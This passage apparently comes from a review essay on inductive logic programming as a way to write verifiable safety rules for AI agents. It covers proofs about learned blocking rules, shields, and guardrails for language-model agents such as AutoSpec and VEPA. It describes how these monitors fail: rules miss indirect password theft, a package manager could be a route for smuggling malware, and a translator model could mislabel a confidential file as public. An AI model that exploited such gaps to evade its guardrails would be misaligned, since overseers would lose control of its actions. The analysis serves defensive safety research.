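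Later work has changed the simplicity entry for deep learning more than any other. Mingard and colleagues measured small networks' preference for simple functions and deliberately weakened it. Teney and colleagues altered it by changing the activation function. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) found that language models match the way people guess logical rules at least as well as Bayesian models with an explicit prior over such rules. So a network can acquire useful preferences among logical rules without anyone declaring them, but nobody can read or edit those preferences.

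The other two entries for deep learning are still correct, but the table has no row for data. Pretraining data shape a network's bias on every later task, and the methods for selective generalisation work by changing what a network learns from fine-tuning data. These are ways to influence a network, but none passes all four tests of explicit control, so the comparison still favours ILP.

The two columns are also less separate than they were. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes a network that trained on millions of artificial formulas and outputs readable rules. A user can inspect these rules like any others, but the training formulas determine which ones the network prefers.

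### Checking and editing a learned program

Control over the bias does not prevent harm by itself. Leech and colleagues connect it to safety by noting that logic lets a user add a required property to the background knowledge, read the learned program, check it against a condition, and edit it.

Suppose an ILP system has learned when to block the actions of a software agent:

`block(X) :- deletes(X), system_file(X).`

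An engineer wants to be sure that the program blocks every unapproved deletion of a system file:

`block(X) :- deletes(X), system_file(X), unapproved(X).`

The computer can check this by *resolution*, a proof method that looks for a contradiction:

1. Assume that the condition is false. Then there is some action, a, that deletes a system file without approval and that the program does not block.
2. Apply the learned rule to a. The action deletes a system file, so the program blocks it.
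3. The program cannot both block a and not block it, so no such action exists.

This proof covers every possible action, including kinds that never appeared in training. Testing on examples could not establish that.

Now suppose the engineer wants the program to block all unapproved deletions. The computer assumes that a is an unapproved deletion that the program does not block. The learned rule applies only if a involves a system file, which does not follow from the assumption, so there is no contradiction. The failed proof also shows what is wrong: the program allows unapproved deletions of ordinary files. The engineer can repair it by adding a second rule:

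`block(X) :- deletes(X), unapproved(X).`

Adding a rule cannot unblock anything, so the first proof still holds. But the engineer has to check that the longer program doesn't block any of the harmless examples.

Checks like these always finish if the program and the condition are both written in Datalog, a restricted form of the programming language Prolog. Cropper and Dumančić explain that Datalog gives up features such as data structures in return for efficiency and this guarantee. Leech and colleagues say that checking a learned logic program is often easy in practice. In the worst case, though, it is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so the time every known method needs can grow exponentially. For one richer class of logical conditions, the worst case is double-exponential. Leech and colleagues report that in 2020 exact methods could check networks with thousands of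 units, and approximate methods could check networks with about 100,000.

The engineer could instead add the property to the background knowledge before training. Leech and colleagues say this guarantees that the learned program satisfies the property, but the guarantee is weaker for prohibitions than for requirements. A requirement such as "block all unapproved deletions" becomes one of the system's own rules and always applies. A prohibition such as "never block a security update" only makes the learner reject programs that contradict it on the known facts. If no recorded update deletes a system file, the learner can still accept the original rule, which will block a later update that deletes one.

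Leech and colleagues add three qualifications. ILP systems that tolerate noise may ignore some examples, so expressing a safety requirement only through examples makes them more likely to meet it but doesn't guarantee that they will. Probabilistic ILP systems can return a program that contradicts the background knowledge. A system with an incomplete search may miss a program that meets every requirement.

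### What the designer has to know

A user who tunes the declarations enough has practically written the answer by hand. Leech and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that heavy tuning requires expert labour, makes the system brittle and can exclude good programs. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn task rules from demonstrations, but still needs a lot of input from the user, who supplies the vocabulary, the declarations and an ordered list of smaller relations to learn. The user splits the task this way because learning it as one program would have made the search too large.

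Leech and colleagues suggest automating the choice of bias. Cropper and Hocquette (2022) automate part of this choice in *Learning logic programs by discovering where not to search*, with a program that, like SHRINKER, uses regularities in the background knowledge to restrict the hypothesis space. This saves labour but carries the same risk, because the regularities may not hold beyond the facts the user supplied.

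Hand-coding is less of a problem for safety than for machine learning research. If an engineer can write down a safety condition, there is no reason to make the system learn it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that move around a simulated grid containing lava. A *shield* calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a chosen threshold. Agents with a shield committed only a few safety violations during training. The agent without one also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept committing violations throughout.

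The lava was a known danger, but experts do worse when they have to anticipate the dangers themselves. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this when it tested expert-written safety rules for agents controlled by language models. For agents that run code, the rules missed only 1 unsafe run but raised 31 false alarms. For simulated household robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. The experts had complete control over these rules, yet the rules were much too strict for the code agents and much too lenient for the robots.

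### Values and perception

Some safety conditions are hard to write in logic. Leech and colleagues think we are unlikely to encode human values completely in logic, because people disagree and because what matters depends on context. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes how the same difficulty has led researchers to look for indirect methods that avoid specifying moral principles.

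One such method is to learn the rules from cases. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applies it to a customer-service chatbot, because company codes of ethics use abstract words such as "honesty" that give little guidance in a particular conversation. A trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer, some facts about the answer, and a verdict on whether the answer is ethical.

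The system's first case was an unethical answer that claimed, without supporting evidence, that a product was a healthy way to lose weight. From this case alone, the system learned that every answer is unethical. The second case was an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, so the system narrowed the rule to answers without such evidence. After later cases, it added a rule against answers that spread a false belief. Anyone reading the first rule could see that it was absurd, which is an advantage over a network with the same fault.

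But the trainer had supplied the facts that the rules depend on, such as `spreadFalseBelief`. Deciding whether an advertisement spreads a false belief is most of the difficulty, and the learned rule does not help with that. Perceptual concepts raise the same problem. Leech and colleagues note that in computer vision, learned concepts have outperformed hand-coded ones, but if a network supplies the symbols, reasoning shortcuts can change what the symbols mean.

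### One changed example

ILP is insensitive to superficial changes in its input, such as new names for relations. But Leech and colleagues warn that reversing the label of a single example can completely change the learned program. In the oats example, suppose someone records bowl 110, which is hot and bright and doesn't reek, as not tasty. The shortest conjunction that fits then changes from "hot" to "hot and reeking", so the learner now rejects bowl 100, which is hot and dull and doesn't reek.

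Some ILP systems limit this effect by tolerating errors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses one such system, ILASP, to learn task specifications for reinforcement learning. The user gives each example a penalty, and ILASP looks for the program with the lowest total of its length and the penalties for the examples it gets wrong. The table shows these totals for the oats with a penalty of 5 per example. The first column covers one tasting of each of the five bowls, and the result for bowl 110 is wrong. The second covers ten tastings of each bowl, and only one of the ten results for bowl 110 is wrong.

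| Program | Five tastings, one wrong | Fifty tastings, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| no rules, so no bowl is tasty | 5 | 95 |
| hot | 7 | 7 |
| hot and reeking | 3 | 48 |

With fifty tastings, ILASP would keep the rule "hot". With five, no penalty would make it keep the rule, because "hot" and the empty program each get one example wrong, so "hot" has the higher total.

This tolerance is a safety risk. If one hot, bright bowl in ten really did make someone ill, ILASP would treat that result like a recording error. A user can prevent this by giving reports of harm a much larger penalty, but has to know which reports to trust.

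### Where ILP stands in 2026

Leech and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that ILP trailed neural networks on almost all tasks, including chemistry and protein-structure prediction, where it had once done well. They thought these results might understate ILP's potential because so few people worked on it. They counted about 130 ILP researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 at a single deep-learning laboratory.

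ILP has improved since then, mostly through better ways of pruning the search. Cerna (2026) reports in *Inductive Logic Programming at Scale* that Popper solves 22% of the training tasks in ARC-AGI-1 on a single processor core, using general-purpose background knowledge. Each task is a puzzle that gives a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule. The result is respectable for so little computation, but people solve the puzzle Cerna shows almost immediately. The puzzles also suit ILP because their grids are already symbolic.

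*Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) notes that many ILP methods can use continuous measurements only after someone has divided them into categories. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) reduces this limitation by adding a solver that learns numerical ranges and inequalities from the data.

Recent applications of ILP are mostly in areas where people want to read the reasons for a decision. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool for modelling and learning legal decisions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses ILASP to explain networks that have learned people's preferences. In the second case, the network still makes the predictions, so a proof about ILASP's rules doesn't apply to the network where the two disagree.

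ILP is therefore not a realistic replacement for the networks that control today's software agents. It would have to work alongside those networks to make the agents safer.

### Turning examples of safe behaviour into specifications

People often cannot state a safety property but can recognise safe and unsafe behaviour, so Leech and colleagues propose that an ILP system learn a readable rule from examples of such behaviour. People could check and edit the rule, and another learning system could then use it. Parts of this idea are older. *Normative design using inductive learning* (2011) used ILP to help design norms, and Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* used it to derive ethical principles from a dialogue with ethicists.

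Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, learned rules from the behaviour of a simulated driving agent. Reinforcement learning had trained the agent to put the safety of pedestrians first. From about 4,000 examples, ILASP learned three rules that covered about 70% of them. One of them tells the car to move slowly in a direction, V1, if the goal lies that way at a distance of more than 2 and a condition about pedestrians holds:

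`not ped_pos(V1,V3), distance(V3)`

Here V3 is a distance. The condition holds if there is at least one distance V3 at which no pedestrian stands in direction V1, which is nearly always true. A reader who does not know the logic well can take it to mean that there is no pedestrian in direction V1 at all, so a readable rule can still mislead.

The researchers then built a second driving agent from the three rules, plus a default slow move for situations that the rules didn't cover. It hit slightly fewer pedestrians per run than the original (0.070 compared with 0.077) and reached the goal in fewer steps. But it hit an average of 0.33 obstacles per run, while the original hit none. None of the three rules mentions obstacles, so the second agent lacked a safe behaviour that the original had learned.

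AutoSpec comes closer to the original proposal because it learns from people's judgements of what is safe. It starts with the experts' rules and a set of agent runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the rules' mistakes and uses ILASP to find conditions that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. It then tries edits to the rules based on those conditions, keeps the best one and repeats.

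In the paper's example, the original rule flags any program that contacts the network. It raises false alarms about package managers, which download software, and misses a program that steals passwords by an indirect route. After two rounds of edits, the rules flag network contact unless it comes from a package manager, and flag any program that reads credentials and contacts an outside host. An engineer who reads the edited rules can see that someone could smuggle in malicious software through a package manager, and can add a condition before anyone tries it.

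Ma and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for household robots, where 1 is perfect. Without ILP to suggest conditions, the scores were 0.48 and 0.67. The paper describes these as results on runs held back from learning, but at least the household score probably includes runs the system learned from, because it covers all 52 unsafe runs in that dataset. In a separate test on a random 30% of tasks held back from learning, the scores were 0.96 and 0.84. A language model that had seen only ten labelled runs scored 0.88 on the household runs in the main comparison, so the rules may be no more accurate than that model on household tasks. The code test may also be too easy, because the researchers generated its safe runs with prompts designed to avoid triggering security conditions.

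The advantage of the rules may be that people can correct them easily. Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification and the language model 2.73. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not test whether the practitioners' edits worked.

AutoSpec can only combine conditions from a library written by people, which has 16 to 24 conditions for each type of agent. It cannot separate a dangerous action from a safe one if no condition in the library distinguishes them. Ma and colleagues point out that the mistakes that remain after learning show where the library needs a new condition, but this only helps with dangers that someone has already observed and labelled.

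### Using the rules to control a network

Leech and colleagues expected that people could transfer the learned rules to another system without loss. Some methods instead build rules into training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) turns logical safety constraints into functions that gradient descent can use. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way were safer and earned more reward than those trained with other kinds of shield.

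Guardrails for language-model agents avoid the transfer. They leave the network unchanged and apply the rules to each action it proposes. In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model, rather than ILP, proposes new rules when the guardrail makes a mistake. A program then checks that no two rules give opposite decisions about the same action. For example, "allow messages to managers" conflicts with "refuse to send confidential data outside the organisation", because a message could contain confidential data and go to a manager at another organisation. A new rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it. On three safety benchmarks, VEPA had higher F1 scores than the other guardrails tested, counting only the actions that its active rules covered.

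The check for conflicts is exact, but it doesn't show that the rules are safe, because two rules that both allow harmful actions never conflict. The guarantee also starts only after another language model has translated the agent's action into a structured record, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this model can make errors. If it records a confidential file as public, the rule against sending confidential data outside will not apply. *PL-Guard* (2026) also relies on a language model to supply the facts, but it keeps the model's uncertainty as probabilities instead of treating each fact as true or false. This helps when the model is uncertain, but not when it assigns a high probability to something false.

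Declared rules offer the most protection where ordinary software can establish the facts, such as whether a command deletes a system file. An engineer can test that software separately, and a proof about the rule then applies to what the agent actually does. For a condition such as "spreads a false belief", the proof is just as valid, but the agent's safety depends mainly on the neural network that determines whether the condition is true.
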